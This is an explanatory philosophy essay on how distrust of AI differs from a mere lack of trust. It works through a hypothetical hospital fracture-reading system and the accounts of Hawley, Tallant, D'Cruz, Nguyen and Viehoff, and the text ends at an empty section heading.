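# Distrust of AI and how it differs from the absence of trust

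## Trust, reliance and the neutral state between trust and distrust

Distrust of artificial intelligence (AI) is the belief or suspicion that an AI system will fail, or may well fail, at something it should do. A person who distrusts a system therefore avoids depending on it or takes precautions. Distrust is different from a lack of trust, since a person can lack trust in a system without having any such belief or suspicion, but the two are easily confused. Philosophers have studied trust between people for decades, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* notes that they long treated distrust as an afterthought.

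In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system reads X-rays and marks suspected fractures. Clinician A trusts it. Clinician B started work this morning, has never seen the system in use and has no view of it. Clinician C has seen it miss fractures in children. If a manager asks the three whether they trust the system, B and C will both say no, but only C distrusts it, because C has evidence of a particular failure and B has no evidence either way.

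### Reliance, trust and contracts

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this definition from the philosopher Richard Holton and adds that the person relying may have doubts. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives chairs and the weather as examples of things people rely on in this way. A clinician who sends a patient home because an AI system marked nothing on the X-ray has relied on the system, whatever she thinks of it.

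Trust includes an attitude. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in AI in terms of a contract, a stated or implied behaviour that people expect of a system. A contract could be that the system marks every visible fracture in an adult wrist, or that it performs equally well for men and women. People trust a system when they believe it will keep a given contract and accept the risk that it will not.

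Each contract applies to a particular context. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that classifies medical samples well when they resemble its training data, and badly when they have features that were rare there, although the task looks the same in both cases. They argue that what people simply call trust in a system rests on many separate contracts. So C might have no complaint about the X-ray system's work on adults.

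Accepting the risk means accepting vulnerability, that is, exposure to a loss if the system fails. The person has to see that the loss would be bad and that it could happen. If a radiologist rereads every film within the hour and corrects the errors before anyone acts on them, A risks very little, and A's relaxed attitude hardly amounts to trust. Similarly, in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who lets another person drive the car home, and then secretly follows the whole way to make sure, no longer seems to trust the driver. Buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car, however, is compatible with trust. An occasional audit of the X-ray system is presumably more like buying the insurance than like following the driver.

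A system's trustworthiness is separate from a person's trust in it, and either can exist without the other. Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A may trust a system because it has an attractive interface, even though it reads X-rays poorly. B may withhold judgement about a system that is excellent at reading adult wrist X-rays because B has not yet seen it work.

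Some philosophers deny that trust requires a belief. Karen Jones, for example, holds that optimism is enough. Parents sometimes trust a teenager with the car even though they suspect he will abuse that trust, because they hope being trusted will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and it is a problem for belief-based accounts of trust between people. It matters much less for the X-ray system, because being trusted will not make the system read films more accurately.

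### Contraries and contradictories

Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, as with "the film shows a fracture" and "the film does not show a fracture". Contraries cannot both be true, but both can be false. For example, "the patient is under ten" and "the patient is over sixty" are contraries, and both are false if the patient is forty.

On the first morning, B neither trusts nor distrusts the system. This is possible because "B trusts the system" and "B distrusts the system" are contraries, which can both be false but can't both be true. "B does not trust the system" is true that morning, because it is the contradictory of "B trusts the system" and so must be true whenever that statement is false.

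| | trusts it | does not trust it | distrusts it | does not distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | false | false | true |
| B | false | true | false | true |
| C | false | true | true | false |

B is in the neutral state, neither trusting nor distrusting. Philosophers commonly hold that such a state exists. D'Cruz (2020), in *Trust and Distrust*, attributes this view to Trudy Govier, Karen Jones, Russell Hardin and Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Ullmann-Margalit's *Trust, Distrust, and in Between* (2001) describes a person suspended between the two attitudes. The neutral state also feels different from distrust, which usually comes with insecurity, cynicism, contempt or fear. Hardin describes the neutral attitude as one of waiting to see.

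On this view nobody can trust and distrust the same party about the same matter, but C can trust the system on adult hips and distrust it on children's wrists. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) similarly says that a person who understands an AI system's limits may rightly trust it on the tasks its developers trained it for and distrust it on other tasks.

*Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice* (Hawley, 2016) uses examples about a neighbour to show that there is more than one way to be in the neutral state. The neighbour has never offered to write Hawley's book chapter, so neither trust nor distrust fits. If the neighbour offers to look after the garden, one of the two attitudes would fit, but Hawley may not know enough to say which. If the neighbour promises to turn the music off at midnight but has broken every such promise before, however, Hawley's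 lack of trust is distrust.

B's position resembles the garden case, and C's resembles the music case. The parallel to the unwritten chapter would be asking B whether she trusted the fracture system to detect pneumonia, a task for which no one designed or offered it. She could decline to answer, and no amount of data on fractures would oblige her to.

Paul Faulkner argues, against the common view, that there is a gap between trust and distrust only if trust means trusting a person to do a particular thing. That kind of trust can be missing simply because one isn't relying on the person. Where trust is a general background attitude towards someone, on his account, losing it leaves distrust.

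D'Cruz replies that this point is about losing trust, and that a person who never trusted has no trust to lose. For example, he neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues as financial planners. He adds that even someone who loses trust can become agnostic rather than distrustful, such as when they learn that a person with a perfect record of reliability had no other feasible option.

The same could happen to A. Suppose A trusts the system because of a published accuracy figure, then learns that the developers measured it on the same images they used for training. The figure is now nearly useless as a guide to new patients, but it doesn't follow that the system reads new films badly. A has lost a reason to trust the system without gaining a reason to suspect it, and is now roughly where B is. A may well begin to distrust the developers, but that is different from distrusting the system. Faulkner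 could still be right that people who feel let down usually end up distrustful, but that tendency wouldn't rule out the neutral state.

### What B and C need

The hospital would waste its effort if it treated B and C alike. B needs evidence, and Jacovi and colleagues list several sources: the opinion of an expert who has examined the system, the system's record since people began using it, and its results on test cases with known answers. The value of this evidence depends on how closely the cases behind it resemble the ones B will see. Good results on X-rays of adults, for example, give B no reason to be confident in the system's readings of toddlers' X-rays.

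Evidence that persuades B to trust the system may leave C's distrust unchanged. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in twenty fractures at this hospital is in a child, and that the system catches every adult fracture but only half of the children's. It then catches 97.5% of all fractures. B could reasonably start to trust the system on the basis of that figure. C can accept the figure and still distrust the system with children, because the figure is consistent with what C saw.

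So C needs something to change. The developers could repair the system by training it further on children's films. The hospital could restrict it to adult patients, or have a radiologist read every child's film as well. After a repair, C would need evidence too, but from new tests on fractures in children.

Persuading C to trust the system without making any of these changes would do harm if it succeeded, because C would then trust the system to do something it cannot do. Jacovi and colleagues link trust that exceeds trustworthiness to misuse. Trust that falls short of trustworthiness leads to disuse, and B is at risk of this if the system is sound for her patients but nobody ever shows her that it is.

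B's further problem is that patients are waiting. Ullmann-Margalit observes that trust and distrust both require reasons, and that a person without sufficient reasons for either needs a presumption, a default to act on until evidence overturns it. The default may favour trust or distrust. She notes that some writers almost take for granted that general distrust is the more justifiable of the two, and she doubts that they are right.

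If B adopts a presumption of distrust, she will read each film herself before looking at the system's marks. To an onlooker she then behaves just like C, but the two would respond differently to evidence. After a month of good results on adult patients, B might drop the precaution with adults, while C would keep his for children. B takes the precaution because she knows too little about the system, and she need not suspect it of anything.

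### Declining to rely without distrusting

Someone who does not use an AI system does not necessarily distrust it. Distrust normally leads people to withdraw, but people also choose not to rely on others for reasons that have nothing to do with distrust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a person who does not count on a colleague's help because the colleague is very busy. Hawley, in an example that D'Cruz repeats, does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be wrong, even offensive, to say that she distrusts them about it.

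People may leave software unused for many reasons other than distrust. A clinician who thinks well of the X-ray system may leave it off because logging in takes longer than reading the film, because the hospital pays for each image, or because she has read films unaided for thirty years and sees no need to stop. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), trust guides the intention to rely on a system, but what people do also depends on such things as saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk.

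Researchers can observe reliance case by case, by recording whether a person accepts or rejects each piece of advice, whereas trust is a broader impression. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore recommends measuring reliance separately, as behaviour. Another reason it gives is that someone may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them, without ever assessing its advice.

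People also rely on systems they distrust. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students as they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students thought highly of their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help, for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI heavily but complained that it made things up, reasoned shallowly and was weak at mathematics. One student called AI terrible at maths but said it was the only option when stuck at two in the morning.

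These complaints are too specific to reflect a mere lack of opinion, so at least some of the students seem to feel distrust. Eight volunteers describing their own habits cannot show how common the pattern is, and Pal and colleagues go rather far in suggesting that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. But the interviews do show that distrust and reliance can occur together, which makes behaviour an unreliable sign of attitude. C, alone on a night shift with no radiologist in the building, might also consult the system about a child's wrist. He would probably check the film with extra care afterwards, as people tend to do when they have to depend on someone they distrust.

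### What remains in dispute

C's state differs from B's, but that doesn't settle what C's state is. C might confidently believe that the system will miss the next child's fracture, or might only have a suspicion that falls well short of a prediction. On Hawley's account, distrusting a party requires believing that it has a commitment, and it is not obvious that an X-ray system has any.

Some philosophers would go further and deny that C distrusts the machine at all. Hawley distrusts certain politicians but only has low expectations of her worn-out car, because distrust in her sense involves moral criticism, which a car does not deserve. If she is right, C has low expectations of the software, and any distrust should be directed at the people who built it, sold it or chose to use it on children.

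Paaßen and colleagues report that earlier work tends to measure trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale. B is hard to place on such a scale, since a middling score could equally come from someone with mixed experience. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, instead uses separate lists of six dimensions of trust and seven of distrust. Having two lists does not establish that people's answers will separate in the same way.

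It is also not clear that distrust helps. C has good reason to be suspicious, but he could still examine a child's film closely and miss the same hairline fracture that the system missed. He could also spend so long rechecking adult films that he has less attention left for the children's.

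## What distrust consists of

Most philosophical accounts of distrust concern one person who distrusts another to do something, such as keep a promise or repay a loan. In her 2014 paper *Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, Katherine Hawley proposed the definition that later writers have mostly tried to repair or replace. On that definition, which D'Cruz quotes, you distrust someone to do something if you believe she has a commitment to do it but do not rely on her to meet that commitment. You trust her if you believe she has the commitment and rely on her to meet it.

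### Believing in a commitment

The belief about commitment explains why Hawley can fail to count on her colleagues for champagne next Friday without distrusting them. They have no commitment to buy any. She would owe them no apology for not expecting a bottle if they brought one, but remorse and an apology would be fitting if she had wrongly suspected a colleague of going back on a promise. D'Cruz describes a person who enjoys bringing snacks to faculty meetings but doesn't want her colleagues to count on the snacks or to think her untrustworthy about them. Both wishes make sense if she has never committed to bringing any.

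Hawley uses "commitment" broadly. Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in Cases of Trust and Distrust*, quotes her as saying that a commitment can be implicit, trivial or unwelcome, and that it can come with a role. A commitment is also not a state of mind. Lewendon-Evans (2020), in a review of Hawley's book *How To Be Trustworthy*, gives the example of someone who accepts an invitation to a party and then can't be bothered to leave the house. She no longer intends to go, but she still has the commitment.

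You can distrust someone over a commitment she has to someone else. In one of Hawley's examples, a friend promises your daughter a lift home from a party, and you show your trust in the friend by drinking several glasses of wine. If you stayed sober because you doubted the promise, you could be distrusting the friend even though she had promised you nothing.

Hawley uses a case from the Wild West to separate commitment from moral obligation. Two armed strangers meet in the desert, where everyone knows that the uneasy truce in town does not apply. Each has a moral obligation not to shoot the other, but neither has promised anything, even implicitly. Hawley concludes that a stranger who shoots shows many vices but not untrustworthiness, and that neither trust nor distrust is appropriate between the two, however confidently each predicts what the other will do.

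Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, replies that an attitude can be inappropriate and still exist. Suppose one of the two wrongly believes that travellers in the wilderness have a commitment to spare each other, and so leaves his gun in its holster. By Hawley's own definition, he trusts the stranger. If he had the same belief but drew his gun because he doubted that she would honour the commitment, he would presumably distrust her. So distrust requires only the belief in a commitment, and is misplaced if there is none. Tallant would also replace commitment with what a person ought to do, so that someone in the desert could distrust a stranger even while knowing that nobody has promised anything.

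Andrew Kirton's example of a shipwrecked sailor, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is harder for Hawley to answer. The sailor and other enlisted men were struggling in the water while their officers were relatively safe in lifeboats. The rescuers had a commitment to save officers first, but the sailor trusted them to ignore it and felt betrayed when they did not. Hawley could say that the rescuers also had an unspoken commitment to help whoever was closest to drowning. But if she can find a commitment wherever someone feels let down, "commitment" means little more than what people may fairly expect of each other.

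On Hawley's account, distrusting someone does not require thinking that they bear ill will. She imagines an honourable person who campaigns honestly and openly to have her imprisoned for heinous crimes that she did commit. The campaigner wishes her ill, but Hawley need not distrust them. Someone who lies and cheats to get what they want deserves distrust even if they bear nobody ill will. A lack of malice therefore does not by itself rule out distrust of software, although Hawley has a separate reason to doubt that objects such as bookshelves can be distrusted, which is that they have no commitments.

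### Reasons for not relying

Tallant (2017) argues against the other half of Hawley's definition with two everyday examples. In one, Hilary needs a Christmas present. An online retailer promises delivery before Christmas, and she knows from past orders and from knowing the staff that it keeps this promise. She buys the present from a local shop instead, because it costs less there and she likes to support local companies. She believes the retailer has a commitment to deliver on time, but she does not rely on it to do so. By Hawley's definition she distrusts the retailer, which is plainly wrong.

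In the other example, Ethel is going on holiday and has accepted Alice's offer to water her plants. An hour later Alistair makes the same offer. He has been having personal problems, and Ethel thinks a regular task would get him out of the house, so she turns Alice down. If Alice asked whether Ethel didn't trust her, Ethel could honestly say that she did.

Tallant repairs the definition by adding a reason. To distrust someone, you must decline to rely on them because you have reservations about whether they can be relied on. Hilary and Ethel have no such reservations. The repair seems right as far as it goes, but "reservations" is vague. Clinician B rereads every film only out of ignorance, yet one could say that she has reservations too. If there is to be a neutral state, "reservations" has to mean suspicion and not just ignorance.

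D'Cruz asks whether doubts about someone's competence are enough for distrust. In one example, your nephew has just earned his law degree and wants to represent you in a difficult court case. You are sure he would try his hardest, but you decline because he is too inexperienced. D'Cruz counts this as distrust if, for example, you suspect him of using you to launch his practice, or think he is neglecting a lawyer's duty to know the limits of his expertise. If he is merely inexperienced and admits it, it is less clear that you distrust him.

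The difficulty arises partly because "committed" has two meanings. The nephew is committed in that he is fervent. In Hawley's sense, he has a commitment once he has taken on the case, and he could fail to meet it through incompetence as easily as through laziness. Hawley also holds that trustworthy people try to avoid commitments they are not competent to fulfil, so she can fault the nephew for offering. Her account therefore allows for distrust based on incompetence, which it must do to be of much use for AI systems, since people often distrust them for this reason.

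The condition about reliance also has a problem. In Tallant's 2022 paper, Elizabeth has ordered food for a work dinner on which her promotion may depend. When it is too late to arrange anything else, a friend texts her that the delivery company means well but has a very poor record. Elizabeth now believes the food won't arrive on time, but she goes ahead with the dinner and hopes it will. Tallant uses the case to show that a person can believe in a commitment, and rely on it, without trusting.

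The case is an equally serious problem for Hawley's definition of distrust and for Tallant's repair of it. Elizabeth still relies on the company, so both versions imply that she does not distrust it, although most people would say that she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who are forced to rely on someone they distrust still keep as much distance as they can. Elizabeth, for instance, might check what she has in the freezer. It is therefore more accurate to say that a distrustful person tends to withhold reliance or take precautions than that she never relies.

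### When failure is no threat

D'Cruz also describes a financier who buys insurance on other people's loans, so that he profits if the borrowers default. He believes the borrowers have a commitment to repay, but he expects them to fail to and so does not rely on them. He therefore satisfies Hawley's definition, and also Tallant's repaired version, since his doubts about the borrowers are the reason he doesn't rely on them. Yet it sounds odd to say that he distrusts people whose failure would make him money. D'Cruz suggests that the case lacks a threat, and that distrust may essentially be a defensive stance.

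The managers of a bank that lent the borrowers the money might have the same opinion of the borrowers as the financier and buy the same insurance. But they would lose money in a default and want the insurance as protection, so it sounds natural to say that they distrust the borrowers. Someone could still insist that the financier also distrusts the borrowers and has found a way to profit from it. D'Cruz offers his suggestion only to readers who feel that the financier's attitude falls short of distrust.

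D'Cruz's own definition, from a 2019 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, includes the defensive element. He treats distrust as a tendency to withdraw from relying on people, or from being vulnerable to them, because one sees them as malevolent, incompetent or lacking integrity. It arises where one has normative expectations, which concern what people should do rather than what they will do. Elizabeth fits this definition because she would withdraw if she could. The financier apparently does not, because he deliberately acquired a stake in the borrowers' failure.

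### How strong the suspicion has to be

If distrust is a response to a threat, one might define it as an active expectation of harm. Krishnamurthy (2015) comes closest to this definition in *(White) Tyranny and The Democratic Value of Distrust*. She draws on Martin Luther King's writing about the 1963 campaign against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama, where she finds an account of distrust as the confident belief that a person, a group or an institution will not act as justice requires.

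King directed this distrust at white moderates, who agreed with him that segregation was wrong. He did not think they bore Black citizens any ill will. He blamed their inaction on fear of ostracism and reprisals, or on a failure to understand, and he was confident that they would not act on their own. He had evidence from Birmingham, where merchants had promised to remove the humiliating racial signs from their stores but took down only a few, and those soon went back up. So even on Krishnamurthy's demanding account, a distrustful person may expect only that others will fail to do what they should, and the harm may come from their inaction rather than from an attack.

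Krishnamurthy also finds an asymmetry between trust and distrust in King's remarks about Bull Connor, Birmingham's police commissioner. Connor showed some restraint towards the demonstrators, but King thought the restraint was tactical and did not trust him. On her view, trusting people means believing that they will act justly and for the right reasons, while distrusting them requires no opinion about their reasons. However, her wording of the belief involved in distrust varies. She writes at one point that people can rightfully distrust someone they merely believe is unlikely to act justly, which is weaker than being confident that he won't.

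Hawley denies that distrust requires a confident prediction of misbehaviour, and D'Cruz agrees. You might distrust a doctor because you suspect she is inattentive, or too easily swayed by drug companies, without expecting her to fail in any particular duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Krishnamurthy's definition need not cover every suspicion of a doctor or a door-to-door salesperson, because she wanted to explain how distrust moves people to resist tyranny. That is fair to her project, but it also means that her definition is too narrow to serve as a general one.

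Clinician C's distrust of the X-ray system shows that distrust does not require confidence that the system will be wrong in the next case. Suppose one in ten children's X-rays shows a fracture, and the system misses half of those fractures. It then misses a fracture on only one X-ray in twenty, so C should expect it to be right about the next child. He still has good reason to distrust it with children.

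Tallant's 2022 paper, by contrast, argues that uncertainty is essential to distrust. In his example, Marcy has poisoned Sam and tells Jack that she will lie about it to stay out of prison. Jack believes that she ought to tell the truth but knows that she won't. Tallant holds that Jack does not distrust Marcy to tell the truth and simply lacks trust in her, because distrust involves a creeping unease about what someone will do. He therefore defines distrust as believing both that someone ought to do something and that it is unclear whether they would.

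This definition gives odd results when the evidence is very strong and when there is hardly any. If C learned that the system missed every fracture in a child, the definition would imply that he no longer distrusted it with children, even though he would guard against it more carefully than before. In Hawley's example, a neighbour offers to look after the garden. She thinks he ought to do as he offered but can't tell whether he will, so by Tallant's wording she already distrusts him. That leaves very few cases in which someone neither trusts nor distrusts. Tallant is right that distrust often comes with unease, but people can be unsure what someone will do without feeling uneasy.

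Distrust therefore doesn't require an active expectation of harm. A person can distrust someone while thinking that they will probably do what they should, provided she has a reason to suspect them in particular, such as a past lapse or a conflict of interest. She can also distrust someone she is certain will fail, as long as the failure would still hurt her.

### Deciding to distrust

Matthes (2015), in *On the Democratic Value of Distrust*, raises a different objection to Krishnamurthy's account. People have less control over what they believe than over what they do, so if distrust is only a belief, they cannot readily adopt it in response to a call to action. Someone could be confident that a political system is unjust and still rely on it for social services. On Krishnamurthy's definition this person distrusts the system, and Matthes fears that such distrust would lead to apathy instead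 of resistance. He prefers Hawley's definition because it includes not relying on the other party, which a person can decide to do.

For Matthes, then, expecting harm doesn't amount to distrust without a refusal to rely. But in such cases a person seems to be deciding how to act on a suspicion. C can decide to stop using the X-ray system on children, but he can't drop his suspicion at will, because it came from the fractures he saw the system miss. B can decide to double-check every film, but that decision won't make her suspicious. Matthes's argument works better as a claim about which kind of distrust is politically valuable, which was his subject. Like Krishnamurthy, he was choosing between concepts of distrust partly by their usefulness.

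Matthes would also add resentment towards those who fail to meet their commitments, because emotions help move people to act. This is plausible for King's campaign but doubtful elsewhere. D'Cruz observes that people who suspect ill will tend to feel resentment, while those who doubt someone's competence are more likely to feel wary or annoyed. If distrust required resentment, Elizabeth might not count as distrusting a delivery company that was sincere but incompetent.

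### One task or the whole person

Hawley and Tallant both analyse what it is to distrust someone to do a particular thing. Faulkner (2015), in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, points out that people don't talk this way. We say that we trust a mechanic to give a fair quote, but not that we distrust him to give one. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton make the same observation, and hold that we simply distrust a person.

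Faulkner thinks that trusting someone to do something combines an action, relying on them, with an attitude, whereas trusting a person in general is purely an attitude. General trust consists of favourable presumptions, for example that the mechanic's quote is honest, that your parents won't read the diary you left on the desk, or that your partner is faithful. Faulkner says that losing these presumptions leaves you with distrust. Some of these presumptions hold only while nobody mentions them. If you tell your partner that you trust them not to have an affair, you reveal that you don't take their faithfulness for granted.

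D'Cruz's reply still holds, since someone who never trusted has no trust to lose, but Faulkner's examples show that it is hard to stay neutral in some relationships. Someone who treats their partner's fidelity as an open question is already suspicious, whereas you might get a second quote for a car repair in a town you are passing through without thinking ill of the mechanic. The difference seems to be whether the two people already presume good faith, and clinicians have no such history with a newly installed X-ray system.

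D'Cruz partly agrees with Faulkner. He accepts that it is odd to speak of distrusting someone to do a task, but suggests that a person may distrust someone within a domain of interaction. You might, for instance, distrust someone with the wiring in your house but not with the plumbing. He had already argued in *Trust within Limits* (2018) that trust works this way.

D'Cruz doubts, however, that distrust stays within one domain as easily as trust does. Suppose you distrust a man with your wiring, rather than simply having no view about him. He has probably offered to do the job, and you have refused. You may suspect that he doesn't know the limits of his competence, in which case you can't rely on him to tell you which other jobs he can do. If you also think he makes such offers recklessly because he doesn't care what happens to you, your distrust will be very broad.

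Even this broad distrust can have limits. You may think badly of a colleague's character and still find it reasonable to rely on him for certain work tasks. In an example D'Cruz credits to Naomi Scheman, a woman may distrust a racist police officer in all his dealings with her but not in his dealings with someone of his own race.

Each step in the wiring example depends on a new belief about the man, first that he misjudges his abilities and then that he doesn't care about you. If you doubt only his ability, and know its limits, you have no reason to extend your distrust. Distrusting a whole person makes most sense when you suspect their will or honesty. Distrust can still spread to neighbouring targets without good reason, which Karen Jones calls "spillover", but the fact that people tend to react this way doesn't show that distrust can't be confined.

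The table compares the definitions. Some of the verdicts are the philosophers' own, and others come from applying their definitions to cases they did not discuss. Krishnamurthy meant her definition for political purposes, so the everyday cases are not a fair test of it. The table omits Faulkner, Domenicucci and Holton because they treat distrust as an attitude to a person and do not define distrust about a single task.

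| Account | Belief required | Action required | Champagne | Wild West | Retailer and plants | Nephew | Financier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley | The other party has a commitment | Not relying on it | No distrust | No distrust | Distrust | Distrust, if his offer creates a commitment | Distrust |
| Tallant, 2017 | The same, with reservations about the other party | Not relying, because of the reservations | No distrust | No distrust | No distrust | Distrust, if his offer creates a commitment | Distrust |
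| Tallant, 2022 | The other party ought to act, and it is unclear whether they would | None | No distrust | Distrust, if one thinks the other ought not to shoot but might | No distrust | Distrust, if it is unclear how he would do | No distrust, if he is certain of default |
| Krishnamurthy | Confidence that the other party will not act justly | None | No distrust | Distrust, if one is confident that the other will shoot | No distrust | No distrust | Distrust, if default is unjust |
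| Matthes | The other party has a commitment, with resentment added | Deciding not to rely | No distrust | No distrust | No distrust | Only with resentment | Only with resentment |
| D’Cruz | The other party is malevolent, incompetent or lacking in integrity | A tendency to withdraw | No distrust | Unclear | No distrust | Depends on the details | Apparently no distrust |

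## Whether an AI system can be distrusted, or only the people behind it

Hawley holds that distrusting someone involves believing that they have a commitment. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could rightly distrust software. A bookshelf has no commitment to hold up books, so an owner who expects it to collapse and keeps the heavy books on the floor has, on Hawley's account, only decided not to rely on it. The same seems true of the X-ray system. Clinician C suspects that it will miss fractures in children, but the software never made a commitment to find them.

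Some medical ethicists object to all talk of trust in AI. DeCamp and Tilburt, quoted in Viehoff's *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023), call such talk a category error because AI isn't the kind of thing that people can trust. The usual reason, according to Paaßen and colleagues, is that machines don't take part in the moral life that people share. For example, it is not clear what it would mean to feel betrayed by a car in the way a person can feel betrayed by a friend.

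People can feel distrust towards machines even if the objection is correct. By Hawley's definition, someone can distrust the X-ray system only by mistakenly believing that it has a commitment. Viehoff therefore asks whether AI is "trust-apt", meaning that trust and distrust can correctly apply to it. If only agents are trust-apt, a woman who says she distrusts her robot vacuum cleaner is either speaking figuratively or assuming it has capacities that it lacks.

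The answer could affect whom people blame when a system fails. Viehoff reports that Mark Ryan and Pepijn Al oppose talk of trusting AI partly for this reason. Ryan thinks it obscures the responsibility of AI companies, and Al thinks it can suggest that the companies share their responsibility with the system or have none.

### Expecting something of the machine and blaming its maker

One reply is to divide the attitude between the machine and the people behind it. On Philip Nickel's account, as Viehoff describes it, trusting a diagnostic system means leaving something valuable to its discretion and expecting it to serve its purpose, as it ought to. "Ought" has the same sense here as when we say a smoke alarm ought to go off when there is smoke. If the system fails, the blame goes to its designer.

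Jacovi and colleagues similarly distinguish the software, which can keep or break a contract, from the developer, who is responsible for it. They favour the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation to carry out what was agreed or expected.

However, they count automation as AI only if the user attributes intent to it, as if it reasoned like a human. They treat other automation as a related but separate case. Suppose C thinks of the X-ray system as a statistical filter, while a colleague thinks it looks for fractures much as a radiologist does. Both have seen it miss the same fractures, and both now check its work on children, but the account covers only the colleague's attitude.

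The restriction also seems unnecessary for distrust. Jacovi and colleagues explain acting in someone's best interest as avoiding events that are bad for that person. Software can avoid such events, or fail to, without intending anything.

A defender of the agent-only view can reply to Nickel that if the sense of betrayal is directed at the designer, then the trust was in the designer all along. Viehoff finds this reply persuasive. By the same reasoning, C would distrust only the developer.

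A person can be suspicious of a thing without being suspicious of its maker. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the example of climbers deciding whether to trust an old rope. The manufacturer's intentions hardly matter to them; they need to know what has happened to that particular rope. He adds that the people who build machine learning systems often don't understand how those systems work inside.

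The same thing could happen at the hospital. Suppose it buys a new X-ray machine that produces images with a different contrast, and the software begins to miss fractures it used to catch. The developer had clearly warned customers not to use the software with other machines. C could think the developer is honest and competent and still suspect the software.

### Distrust as active questioning

Nguyen thinks "trust" and "distrust" are the right words for some attitudes to objects. On his account, to trust something to do a task is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept at once that the thing will do the task, and to deflect questions about whether it will. An experienced climber trusts her rope in this sense when she no longer thinks about whether it will hold.

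Nguyen defines distrust as "an actively questioning attitude". A person can also be in a neutral state between trust and distrust, open to questioning the thing or not, as the situation suggests. Nguyen trusts the pavement, distrusts icy ground, and is neutral about the average hiking path, where he may walk without thinking until he comes to a bumpy patch. These attitudes don't require the ground to have commitments. The definition also allows for distrustful reliance, since a person crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes may test each step and then put her weight on it.

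Nguyen discusses trust in phones and search engines but doesn't work out what it would mean to distrust an AI system. By his definition, C would presumably distrust the X-ray system with children if he were disposed to ask, on each film, whether it had missed something. General doubts about such systems would not be enough. Nguyen describes a memory researcher who studies how memory fails but never questions her own recollection of breakfast, and he says she still trusts her memory.

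This definition fits C but not B, who questions the system out of ignorance rather than suspicion. Nguyen could reply that her questioning lacks the inertia of a real attitude, since good results would soon end it. But his own experience shows that someone can persistently question people without having a low opinion of them. After a head-on collision, he couldn't stop worrying about other drivers, although he rated their goodwill and responsiveness as highly as before.

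A person can also distrust something without questioning it. If C were certain that the system would fail with children, he would have no questions left, but he would distrust it even more. Viehoff's version of the account covers this case. He says that when people don't need to rely on a thing, distrust may consist of a disposition not to rely on it and a belief that one shouldn't. When they do rely on it, they tend to feel an urge to monitor it, or anxiety if they can't.

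Questioning is therefore better understood as one way people show distrust. C's questioning is distrustful because he suspects that the software will miss a fracture it is supposed to find. He can suspect this and guard against it without any mistaken belief about what software is. The category-error objection would apply if he also thought that the software had wronged him and owed him an apology.

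Even Nguyen, who thinks we can feel betrayed by objects, doesn't claim that they deserve moral criticism. In his view, we feel betrayed when something we have made part of our own functioning, such as a car's steering, stops working. He is only annoyed when a bookshelf collapses.

### Whether people need to be able to distrust machines

Viehoff treats the dispute as a question about which concept of trust it would be best for people to have. He thinks it would matter little if everyone adopted the same concept and understood it. In practice people may apply the word "trust" to machines while keeping assumptions that make sense only for agents, which is what worries Ryan and Al. Viehoff replies that such critics have overlooked distrust. His argument can be set out in five steps:

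1. People can distrust a thing only if they regard it as trust-apt.
2. Agent-only accounts imply that AI systems are not trust-apt.
3. People who accept such an account can therefore only decline to rely on an AI system.
4. Distrust gives people more than this, including emotional distance, anger and resentment. They need these responses when large companies, whose aims may differ from theirs, more or less force them to use a technology that is hard to understand.
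5. This benefit probably outweighs the risk that talk of trust will make people gullible about AI.

He concludes that people should have a concept of trust that extends to AI, though he admits that the comparison in the last step is partly empirical and hard to predict.

The third step goes too far. C can warn his colleagues that the software misses fractures in children, and ask them to check every child's film, without using the word "distrust". He can also be angry with the developer or the hospital. If the hospital requires him to keep using the software, he can still have low expectations of it, as Hawley has of her worn-out car.

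But distrust usually involves more than low expectations. We can expect little of Hawley's old car without thinking that it ought to run better. People who say they distrust a diagnostic system usually mean that it falls short of a standard it should meet. Viehoff suggests that saying so can put pressure on designers to meet the standard, much as trusting a teenager may encourage him to behave well. If the agent-only view became common, a company could answer such complaints by saying that it was a mistake to talk of trust at all.

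The case for resentment is weaker. Viehoff accepts that resenting a machine may not be fitting and argues only that it may be useful. But anger at software probably hurts a company less than anger at the company itself, so the resentment could produce the confusion about responsibility that Ryan and Al fear.

For the last step, Viehoff mentions evidence that laypeople are more likely to trust untrustworthy AI than untrustworthy humans. If so, they may need distrust more urgently, but they may also be gullible already. More reassuringly, he also reports that people who think AI can be judged trustworthy or untrustworthy are no more likely than others to hold it fully morally responsible. Neither finding shows that people gain more from being able to distrust AI than they lose through gullibility.

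Even if the whole argument succeeded, it would show only that distrust of machines is useful, not that it is correct. C's suspicion, if it is correct, is correct because of how the software performs on children. Viehoff's argument is more helpful for choosing among the accounts that allow distrust of machines. He sees some reason to prefer moderate accounts like Nickel's, because if people didn't think machines ought to do anything, saying that they distrusted one would be less of a criticism.

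### Distrusting a use of AI

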